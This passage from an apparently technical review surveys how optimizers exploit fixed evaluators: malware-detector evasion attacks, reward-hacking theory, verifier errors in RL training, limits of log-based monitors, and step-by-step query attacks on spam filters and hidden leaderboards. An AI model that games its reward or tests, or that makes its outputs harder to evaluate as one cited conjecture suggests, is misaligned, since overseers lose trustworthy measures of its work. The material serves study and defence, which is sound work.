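Anderson and colleagues grouped earlier attacks by whether the attacker can see the detector's gradient, its score or only its verdict. An attacker who sees only the score has to try a change and check whether the score falls. When the attacker sees only the verdict, most attempts reveal almost nothing, because a file that nearly passed gets the same answer as one that was nowhere near passing.

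Their review covers attacks by Grosse and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Dang and colleagues, and Hu and Tan. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) used both gradients and scores to attack the same Windows detector, which is retrained monthly to adapt to new malware.

| Attacker sees | Study | Target | Evasion rate | Did the altered files work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
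| Gradient | Grosse and colleagues | Android detector | 50–84% | Produced no files |
| Gradient | Li and colleagues | Windows detector | 100% | Produced no files |
| Score | Xu and colleagues | Two PDF detectors | 100% | Checked by running them |
| Score | Li and colleagues | The same Windows detector | 13% | Changes designed to preserve function |
| One bit | Dang and colleagues | PDF detectors | 100% | Checked with a separate test |
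| One bit | Hu and Tan | Windows detector | 100% | Searched over features, not files |
| One bit | Anderson and colleagues | Windows detector | 10–24% | Eight of ten ran |

Evasion rates don't fall steadily as the attacker sees less. Two of the one-bit attacks succeeded every time, but both had information from another source. Dang and colleagues had a separate test of whether an altered file still behaved maliciously. They counted how many changes it took to flip the detector's verdict while the file still passed that test, which gave them a graded score from yes-or-no answers but took extra queries. Hu and Tan built a substitute for the detector, as Papernot and colleagues did for image classifiers, but they needed to know every feature the detector used.

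The gradient attack by Li and colleagues did far better than their score-based search, but gradients may not explain the whole gap. The score-based search had to alter real programs, while the gradient attack changed the numbers that represent a file inside the detector, and those numbers may not match any working program.

The choice of detector mattered at least as much. When Li and colleagues ran the same score-based search against a different detector, MalConv, it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. They suggest that the search did badly against their main detector because small, local changes to a program hardly affected its score, so the score gave little indication of which changes helped. The 13 percent may also be too low, because they attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector in their study had caught with confidence.

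### When learning does worse than chance

Quertier and colleagues compared two learning methods with choosing changes at random, using four detectors. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward each possible change will lead to and picks the one with the highest estimate. The other method, REINFORCE, makes sequences of changes more likely if they end in success. Three detectors were research models that returned a score, and the fourth was a commercial antivirus product that returned only a verdict.

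| Detector | Feedback | DQN | REINFORCE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | Score | 67% | 80% | 25% |
| MalConv | Score | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Grayscale | Score | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Commercial product | One bit | 30% | 70% | 50% |

When the detector returned a score, both methods beat random choice, by a wide margin on Ember. Against the commercial product, DQN did worse than random choice. It succeeded 61 percent of the time during training but only 30 percent on new files.

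Quertier and colleagues attribute this to how the reward was assigned. When the detector returns a score, each change earns a reward based on how the score moved. When it answers only yes or no, only the last change before a "benign" verdict earns a reward, even if earlier changes contributed most to that verdict. DQN learned to value one change that often came last, and in testing it used that change alone. REINFORCE kept using combinations of changes, including changes that had never earned a reward directly.

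The commercial product was slow to respond, so the researchers tested only 50 files on it. Random choice succeeded on about 25 files, DQN on 15 and REINFORCE on 35. The gap between the two learning methods is too large to be chance, but each method's gap from random choice is only about two standard errors. Hiding the score didn't keep the product safe, since even random changes got half of the files past it. These rates are more trustworthy than the 2018 ones because the researchers counted broken files as failures and ran the successful ones to check that they still behaved as before.

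Quertier and colleagues also describe a toolkit by Song and colleagues that was built to avoid corrupting files. It evaded Ember and MalConv more than 75 percent of the time and commercial products roughly 32 to 48 percent of the time.

### Retraining on evasive files

Developers can add evasive files, labeled as malicious, to the training data and retrain the detector, which is a form of adversarial training. Anderson and colleagues did this with the 1,543 evasive ransomware files that their agent found during training, and the agent's evasion rate on the test files fell from 12 to 8 percent.

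On 200 files, that is a drop from about 24 evasions to 16, which could easily be chance. The agent had also learned its strategy against the old detector and never trained against the new one. Many image defences looked strong in tests of this kind but failed once the attack adapted. Anderson and colleagues also noted that their file-editing software left recognizable traces, so the retrained detector may have learned to recognize the software instead of the malware.

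Other early results on retraining conflict. Quertier and colleagues report that Fang and colleagues cut an attack's success rate from 19.13 to 3.1 percent by retraining, but Anderson and colleagues report that Hu and Tan found retraining had little effect.

Li and colleagues ran a tougher test by repeating each attack against the retrained detector. Training on gradient-altered inputs reduced the gradient attack's success from 100 percent to as little as 3.2 percent. Training on evasive programs reduced the score-based attack's success from 13 to 5.1 percent. But detectors retrained on evasive programs still failed every time against the gradient attack, and those retrained on gradient-altered inputs were mostly no better than the original against the score-based attack.

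Protection also depended on the size of the changes. At the most sensitive of the three detection thresholds, even the most robust of the detectors trained against small gradient-based changes missed an average of 70 percent of attacks that used larger changes.

Adding more evasive programs to the training data cut the score-based attack's success rate further, to about 3 percent. But training took 77 times as long as for the undefended detector, and the share of ordinary malware caught fell by 32 to 44 percent. The faster-training version, which cut the attack's success rate to 5.1 percent, took about three times as long to train as the undefended detector and caught nearly as much ordinary malware.

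### How detectors decay over time

Detectors also become less accurate even when no attacker targets them specifically. New kinds of malware appear and legitimate software changes, so a detector trained on old files has to classify new ones that look different. Researchers call this *concept drift*.

Many early studies missed it because they split their files at random into training and test sets, so the detector could learn from files newer than the ones it was tested on. *TESSERACT* (2018) proposed rules for testing Android malware detectors more realistically. One rule is that every training file must be older than every test file. In an extended version of the same name, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) applied these rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10 percent of them malicious.

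They measured performance with the F₁ score, which here combines the share of flagged apps that really are malicious with the share of malware that the detector catches. To summarize N months of results, they used the area under the curve over time:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ (F₁(k) + F₁(k + 1))/2

where F₁(k) is the score in month k and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. This is close to a simple average. A detector that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in three successive months gets 0.6.

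Two well-known detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, scored 0.85 and 0.84 with random splits. When Kan and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, their scores averaged 0.50 and 0.49. Drebin caught an average of 39 percent of malware over those years.

Labelling every new app and retraining monthly raised the averages to 0.79 and 0.82. That required 201,490 labels over four years, or about 138 a day, but Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 apps a day by hand. Labelling only the 1 percent of apps that the detector classified with the least confidence took 1,993 labels and raised the averages to 0.63 and 0.65, nearly half of the full improvement.

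More recent data show a similar decline. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Detectors that use static features had F₁ scores of about 0.9 on apps similar to their training data, 0.39 to 0.44 after a short gap in time, and 0.28 to 0.36 after a longer one. Combining static features with an app's behaviour and program structure raised the best score after the longer gap to 0.48. All scores after a gap varied widely around these averages.

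The speed of decay depends on the type of file and the choice of data. Kan and colleagues found much less drift in Windows programs, where a detector averaged 0.80 over 21 months. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that both follow the earlier rules and cover the same years. All five detectors scored consistently higher on one than on the other. Chow and colleagues also warn that a lucky choice of dates can make a detector look better than it is.

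Measurements of how a detector's accuracy declines over time can't show how much of the decline comes from attackers searching for its errors. Some malware developers test their programs against scanners, but accuracy would also fall if new malware looked different for other reasons.

Some developers add a separate drift detector, which flags files that the malware classifier is likely to misjudge. The developer can then ignore the classifier's verdict on those files or use them for retraining. An attacker may have to fool both models. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) found cases where an attack that worked on the classifier did not work well on the drift detector.

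## Is exploitation of a fixed evaluator inevitable?

In the experiments so far, policies exploited some fixed evaluators but not others. Several theoretical papers argue that exploitation is unavoidable, or nearly so. Most of their theorems prove only that an exploit exists, meaning the evaluator wrongly prefers at least one possible output or policy. They don't prove that a particular optimizer will find it. For example, the divide-by-four leap-year function passes its four tests even if no model ever writes it.

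### Proxies that rank policies in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

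If no such pair exists among the policies under consideration, the proxy is unhackable. It may still score two policies equally when one is better.

In one example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

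The two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise. The kitchen policy is worth 1 point to the owner and earns no proxy reward. The attic policy is worth half a point to the owner and earns half a point of proxy reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

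Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. A policy's average reward is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) counts how often the policy does so, with later steps counting for less. We can picture each policy as a point with these counts as its coordinates. Each reward function then has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the true and proxy rewards have different directions, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, and a reward that is the same for every policy.

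The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy along with all small variations of it. Examples are the set of all stochastic policies and the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, so considering only well-trained policies doesn't avoid the problem.

In a finite set of policies, the harmful small step may not be available. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the points representing the policies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a non-constant reward can only rank the policies in one order or its reverse.

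The same paper extends the analysis to policies trained in an imperfect simulation of the world. Exploits are again essentially unavoidable in large policy sets, and even a finite set doesn't guarantee a useful simulation free of exploits. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which a looser version of the problem cannot occur.

Knowing that an unhackable proxy exists doesn't help a designer find it. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, rewarding each room equally is safe. If the last room is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly gives a higher reward for cleaning the other two than for cleaning that one. The designer would need to know the true values fairly well to tell these cases apart.

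The theorem is weak as a prediction about training because it counts tiny errors, as well as policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

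*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. A proxy is hackable under the stricter definition but not this one if true quality peaks during training and then declines slightly, but stays well above its starting level even at the highest possible proxy score. The less strict definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it still assumes that training reaches the proxy's optimum.

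### Why no gate can be right about every candidate

A gate for a self-improving system must decide whether a proposed version is really better than the current one. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat agents as programs and ask whether a gate could accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. They require only that the gate be a program that always finishes with an answer. They use a very simple true score, which is 1 if a program eventually outputs 1 on a particular input and 0 otherwise.

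Even for this score, no such gate exists. The proof constructs a candidate that makes the gate wrong:

1. Start with a current agent p that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate q that contains the gate's code and can refer to its own code. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such a program exists.
3. When q runs, it first runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
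4. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

The gate always returns an answer, so q always finishes. The gate is wrong either way, because q is no better than p if the gate accepts it and is an improvement if the gate rejects it. This is a *diagonal argument*, a type of proof that shows that a procedure fails by applying it to an object built from that procedure.

Making the gate random does not help if its chance of error must stay below one third on every candidate. An ordinary program could work through all possible coin flips and return the more likely verdict, and the proof would then apply to that program. The problem also remains if the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, because the list can contain a candidate like q.

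Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of all other programs. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is bad if the evaluator accepts it and good if the evaluator rejects it.

### What a cautious gate gives up

A gate can avoid false acceptances by rejecting anything it can't verify. When it rejects q, q outputs 1, so the system loses an improvement but accepts nothing bad. At the extreme, a gate that rejects every proposal never makes a false acceptance, but it prevents all progress.

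A more useful cautious gate accepts a candidate only with a proof that it is better. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, works this way. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate rejects infinitely many improvements. In their setting, proving an improvement includes proving that the current agent fails. An agent can fail by running forever, and no sound proof system can prove this in every case where it is true. Such a gate also needs a formal definition of "better", which developers rarely have for an essay or a conversation.

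Another way to avoid the problem is to limit what the gate has to judge. If the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many candidates, the gate can run them all and compare the results. The diagonal candidate then fails because it would have to run the whole gate within that number of steps, and the gate takes more.

But the gate's guarantee now covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises while the true score falls. For example, suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, and each update makes it fast enough on one task but wrong on another. After five updates, the agent is fast on five tasks and wrong on the other five, so its time-limited score has risen from 0 to 5 while its true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens even though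 the gate applies its own measure correctly every time and no candidate tries to deceive it.

This second result is closer to the failures researchers have measured. The diagonal argument rules out a gate that is perfect for every possible candidate, but it doesn't show how often a real gate will fail. A coding model doesn't normally submit a patch containing a working copy of its reviewer. The argument becomes more relevant if the system that proposes updates can learn to predict the gate's decisions.

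### Effort moves towards what the evaluator measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer doesn't measure. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluator measures only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluator, and that its effort is limited. The agent then acts as if each dimension had the following weight:

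- measured: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the dimension's true value to the designer and r is its weight in the evaluator's score. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluator, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a coding agent divides its effort between passing tests, which the evaluator measures, and keeping the code readable, which it doesn't. Let w and r be 1, and let quality in each dimension equal the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split would maximize total quality. If λ is 0.5, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into passing tests, and total quality is about 5 percent below that maximum. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23 percent.

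Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they ideally should, and that total value is always below the best achievable. They call this reward hacking, but it is a weaker claim than saying that quality declines, as it does in overoptimization. An agent that starts out poor at both tasks could end up with the 80–20 split and still improve at both.

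The proof also depends on the evaluator not measuring some dimensions. A single overall score can reflect every dimension, though Wang and Huang argue that it can measure only one. If the score equals the designer's true value, an agent that maximizes it will reach the ideal. The exact evaluator in the access-gate experiment returned one number, and training on it improved the policy's explanations.

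A second theorem concerns agents that use many tools. If every pair of tools can interact in ways that matter, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. If developers can run at most ten checks per tool, they could cover all 55 dimensions for 10 tools, but only about 20 percent for 100 tools and 2 percent for 1,000. Coverage falls towards zero unless the number of checks grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

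Wang and Huang conclude that hacking also becomes more severe without limit, but this does not follow from their model. With the values from the coding example and λ at 0.5, total quality is about 5 percent below the ideal when the evaluator covers 20 percent of the dimensions, and only 1 percent below when it covers 2 percent. The shortfall shrinks because a few measured dimensions draw little effort away from the rest.

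They also propose a "distortion index", the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's, to predict problems before deployment. They say a measured dimension gets too little effort if its index is below 1. But in the coding example, lowering r to 0.8 gives the tests an index of 0.9, and the tests still get 76 percent of the effort instead of the ideal 50. The index is better used to compare dimensions with each other.

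Wang and Huang also make two conjectures. The first is that, above some level of capability, an agent will start working to make its outputs harder to evaluate. The second is that a more capable agent could then produce worse results for its designer. Both conjectures depend on stronger assumptions than the theorems do, and neither has a complete proof.

### How accepted errors spread during training

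None of these theorems describes how a policy changes during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) does, for a fixed verifier that answers only yes or no. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so its only mistakes are the incorrect responses it accepts, which they call hacks. They also treat training as a smooth process that always moves the weights in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest.

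Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let the *hacked share* q be the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q). These figures are illustrative:

| Stage of training | Accepted (p) | Hacked share (q) | Correct, p(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Middle | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| Late | 90% | 50% | 45% |

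The hacked share rises throughout, but at first correctness rises too, because the verifier accepts many more responses. Correctness starts to fall when

p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance.

To find out when the hacked share grows, Moya and colleagues divide responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, a vector s gives the direction in which to change the policy's weights to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

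(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is *hack bias*. Hacks earn reward, so they influence each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. This term is never negative. If the vectors stay the same, it grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself.

The first term, *leakage*, measures whether changing the weights to favour correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. Leakage is positive, and adds to the hack bias, when learning to solve a problem properly also makes a shortcut more likely. If that learning makes the shortcut less likely, leakage is negative and may outweigh the hack bias.

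The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses, one from each group, each with its own adjustable weight. In this case, the hacked share grows only if the hack is already more likely than the correct response.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a small simulation with eight prompts and four trainable weights. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, where q is the initial hacked share, so the hacked share should begin to rise only if q is above 25 percent. When q was 10 percent, both acceptance and correctness improved. When q was 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and when q was 50 percent, correctness fell throughout.

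The rejected responses also affected the outcome. Across runs that started with a hacked share of 30 percent, only the features of the rejected responses differed, which changed the initial leakage. Correctness rose briefly and then fell when the initial leakage was +1, but it kept improving when the leakage was −3. Two policies that start with the same acceptance rate and hacked share can therefore end up with very different correctness under the same verifier.

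The growth condition describes only the current moment, because the vectors change as the policy learns. It also doesn't account for the random samples and larger steps used in real training. It explains how a hack the policy already produces can spread, but not how the policy first discovers one.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detecting hacking if it uses only the logged prompts, responses and verdicts, and quantities calculated from them.

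Suppose two cases have the same prompts, verifier and starting policy, but every accepted response is correct in the first case and some are wrong in the second. The reward depends only on the verdict, so with the same random choices, training samples the same responses and makes the same updates. The records are therefore identical, and a monitor that uses only these records must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however long the record is.

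Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't show which ones. Swapping "correct" and "wrong" in any labelling of the accepted responses leaves the record unchanged, so a monitor's verdict on any particular response is wrong under one of the two labellings.

The same swap defeats any automatic correction that relies only on the record. A change that makes hacks less likely under one labelling makes correct responses less likely under the other. A KL penalty can't avoid this because it limits how far the policy moves but not whether it moves towards hacks. For example, if the KL divergence from a reference policy is 0.02, the probability of a hack can be at most 10 percentage points higher or lower than under that policy.

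These proofs treat every possible labelling of the accepted responses as plausible, but developers usually know more. A programmer who reads the divide-by-four function can see that it ignores the rule for century years. A monitor can also work well on particular tasks without a general guarantee, as Mahmoud and colleagues' measure did in their rubric experiments.

### Correcting training with audits

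An audit adds the missing information by checking whether an accepted response is correct. Changing the weights to make the errors it finds less likely could also make correct responses less likely, because both depend on the same weights.

Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate, a method they call *projected audit correction*. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so any probability the remaining correction takes from hacks must go to correct responses. They prove that the method makes hacks less likely and correct responses more likely, provided the audits cover all the hacks the policy produces and the correction is stronger than the reward's pressure towards hacks.

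Developers can audit a random sample of responses instead of every one. If they check each accepted response with a probability of one quarter, they can count each error they find four times, which gives the right correction on average. Rarer audits need larger multipliers and give noisier corrections. The correction is guaranteed to be right on average only for kinds of responses that have some chance of being audited.

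The method was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint gave a wrong answer that passed the check.

After 20 rounds of ordinary training on the verifier's reward, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. With the correction and audits of every accepted response, 97.2 percent were correct, and with audits of a quarter of accepted responses, 95.2 percent were correct.

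This is a very large improvement, but the conditions favoured both the hack and its correction. Before the main training, the researchers trained the model on examples of which 30 percent were correct, 30 percent were hacks and 40 percent were responses the verifier would reject, so the model didn't have to discover the hack. The correction was easier because the audits were always right. On a realistic coding task, properly checking a quarter of accepted responses would take a great deal of work.

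### When exploitation need not happen

An evaluator has no blind spots if it checks every relevant input against the right answer. A leap-year test could cover all 8,417 years from 1583 to 9999. A function that stored every answer would pass, but it would also do what the developer wanted for those years. The access gates discussed earlier were small enough for a similar check. Such a check can still fail if the range of inputs or the rule for judging them is a poor match for the true objective.

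The policy may also be unable to produce the outputs that the evaluator misjudges. A system that can only choose from twenty programs that people have audited can't submit a new one that exploits the tests. A language model that writes freely has no such firm limit, and the range of outputs it can produce may widen as it learns. In the access-gate experiment, for example, a model with more preparatory training did more damage under the same flawed check.

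An agent may not find a reachable exploit if it searches too little. Drawing fewer samples makes a rare error less likely to turn up, and stopping optimization against a reward model before true quality peaks has a similar benefit.

Finally, doing the task properly may be easier than finding the loophole. In Moya and colleagues' simplest case, if a policy gives the correct response 60 percent of the time and an accepted error 5 percent of the time, training on the verifier's reward lowers the hacked share, even though the verifier rewards both equally. If the same policy were correct only 1 percent of the time on a harder problem but still produced the accepted error 5 percent of the time, training would raise the hacked share.

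## Does keeping the evaluator secret help?

A developer who can't remove an evaluator's blind spots can try to stop the policy from learning where they are. One way is to hide the evaluator's code, weights or test cases while still telling the policy whether each output passed. Another is to hide the verdicts or make them less detailed, for example by reporting pass or fail instead of a score. The developer can also keep a second evaluator whose verdicts never influence the policy.

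In the leap-year example, the developer might stop the model from opening the test file, report only whether all four tests passed, or set aside a test for 1900 until the work is finished. The first two measures make it harder to write a function that stores the expected answers. Neither prevents the model from submitting the divide-by-four function, which it can write without knowing anything about the tests. Only the test for 1900 would catch that mistake.

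### How many queries reveal a hidden rule

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) analyzes how quickly an attacker can get past a classifier without seeing how it works. Its main example is a spammer who sends messages to a test account to see which ones the filter blocks. The spammer starts with one blocked message, one that gets through, and an ideal sales message. Each departure from the ideal adds a penalty, such as one point for each word added or removed. The spammer tries to find a message that gets through with close to the lowest possible penalty, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

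They concentrated on linear classifiers, which block a message if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the attack has four steps:

1. Start with the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the accepted one. The verdict must flip at some point, and the last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is almost exactly at the threshold, then move it a known distance away.
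3. For each other feature, find how far it has to change to flip the verdict. A feature that has to change half as far has twice the weight.
4. Go back to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the filter accepts the message.

The attacker can get as close as they like to the smallest change that evades the filter. Each query halves the search range, so 20 queries can locate a value to about one part in a million. A filter with 1,000 features would then take roughly 20,000 queries. Sending them would take under six hours at one message per second, but more than six months at 100 messages a day.

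Words are harder to work with, because a message either contains a word or doesn't. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the attacker doesn't need to know which words can affect the verdict. The attacker starts from the accepted message and keeps removing differences from the ideal one, or replacing two differences with one, as long as the message still gets through. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice as many differences as the best possible one. If a message with fewer than half as many differences could get through, its most useful difference would help more than the two least useful differences in the current message combined, so the attacker could still have replaced those two with that one.

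Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker knew only a list of English words.

| Words the attacker knew | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
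| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

These figures leave out the 16.3 percent of naive Bayes runs and 27.6 percent of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that flipped the verdict. A real spammer could probably have started again with a different pair of messages. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected an attacker who knew about spam to need far fewer queries.

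*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result to classifiers whose accepted or rejected inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. The attack also needs only polynomially many queries, and the attacker never has to reconstruct the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs.

Hiding the rule therefore delays an attacker, and the length of the delay depends on how many queries the attacker can make. A mail provider might notice an account that receives thousands of nearly identical messages. In training, however, the developer supplies the verdicts on purpose. A run that scores 512 outputs at each of 1,000 steps gives the policy 512,000 verdicts, more than the median attack needed in any row of the table. The comparison is loose, because those verdicts cover many different tasks and the policy doesn't choose its outputs to probe the evaluator.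 Still, hiding the code does little to reduce the feedback that training relies on.

Secrecy can protect a rule that accepts very few inputs. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that accepts only two. An attacker who knows one and wants the other can only guess, and with 40 yes-or-no features there are about a trillion possibilities. Passwords are secure for the same reason. But an evaluator of essays or programs has to accept many different outputs, so a search is much more likely to find one that passes.

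### How a hidden test set wears out

Researchers have studied secrecy most closely in test sets with hidden labels. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, gives participants the test examples without the correct answers. Participants submit predictions, see a score on a public leaderboard, and try again. The leaderboard score is a proxy for the true objective, which is accuracy on new examples from the same source.

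*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone could raise that score without learning anything about the task. Suppose there are 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits sets of random guesses, most of which score within a point or two of 50 percent, then keeps the sets that scored at least 50 percent and takes a majority vote among them on each example. On average, the kept sets match slightly more labels than chance would predict, and the vote combines their small advantages. By a rough calculation, the vote would score about 58 percent after 500 submissions and 61 percent after 1,000. On other examples, it would still be right half the time.

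The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden labels. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, far too fine to interfere with this attack. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack works even with scores rounded to the nearest 1/√n, or about 1.6 percentage points in this example.

The damage comes from choosing submissions in response to earlier scores. If someone fixes m classifiers before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

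2m · exp(−2ε²n)

Testing 1,000 fixed classifiers takes about 13,000 examples to keep every score within 2 percentage points of the truth with 95 percent probability, while testing a million takes only about 22,000. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that this slow growth does not hold when later questions depend on earlier answers. If the evaluator returns exact averages, the number of examples may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions.

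An analyst can overfit a test set even when using it only to confirm patterns found in the training data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 features of random noise and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be more than 50 percent accurate on new data. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the training data if the test data showed the same correlation. A classifier built from 500 of these features scored over 63 percent on both sets. The test set was no longer an independent check, because the analyst had already used it to choose the features.

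### Noise and the Ladder

Adding noise to the answers can keep a test set reliable for more questions. Dwork and colleagues borrowed the idea from *differential privacy*. A procedure is differentially private if changing any one record in the data would leave the probabilities of its results almost the same. An analyst who receives such answers learns about the data as a whole but very little about individual examples. The analyst's next question then can't depend much on the peculiarities of those examples, so the test set remains nearly as good as a new one.

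If each answer includes independent noise, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so ten times as much data supports about a hundred times as many questions instead of ten times. Slower methods can answer far more, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer more than about n² arbitrary adaptive questions with n examples.

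The 2015 paper proposed a method called Thresholdout, which uses the test data more sparingly. An analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, and a program calculates it on both the training and the test data. If the two values are within a slightly randomized threshold of each other, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the test value with noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the program stops responding.

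In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false gain. In a second simulation, where 20 of the features carried weak information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The threshold allowed the reported accuracy to be wrong by up to 4 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues also used looser settings than their proof requires.

Blum and Hardt designed their Ladder mechanism for leaderboards, which need to show only the best result so far. It shows a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the best error rate is 20 percent and the margin is 1 percentage point. A submission at 19.5 percent leaves the displayed score at 20, while one at 18.3 percent changes it to 18, after rounding. With this margin, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions a participant makes, so participants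 can't learn much from it about individual labels.

Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n hidden labels, the Ladder's error is at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), up to a constant factor. With 4,000 hidden labels, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 raises this limit by about 13 percent, while the false gain available under Kaggle's ordinary scoring rises roughly tenfold. They also made a version that sets its own margin, based on how much the errors of the new submission differ from those of the previous best. Under the majority-vote attack, this version's displayed score stayed within the range expected by chance.

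Participants with several accounts can weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. An organizer who expects someone to use ten accounts would therefore need about ten times as many test examples as for one account.

The Ladder would also make a poor training reward. It would give most outputs the same score, so the policy would learn almost nothing, as with the outcome-only evaluator in the access-gate experiment. Coarser verdicts slow learning of the intended task as well as the search for the evaluator's errors.

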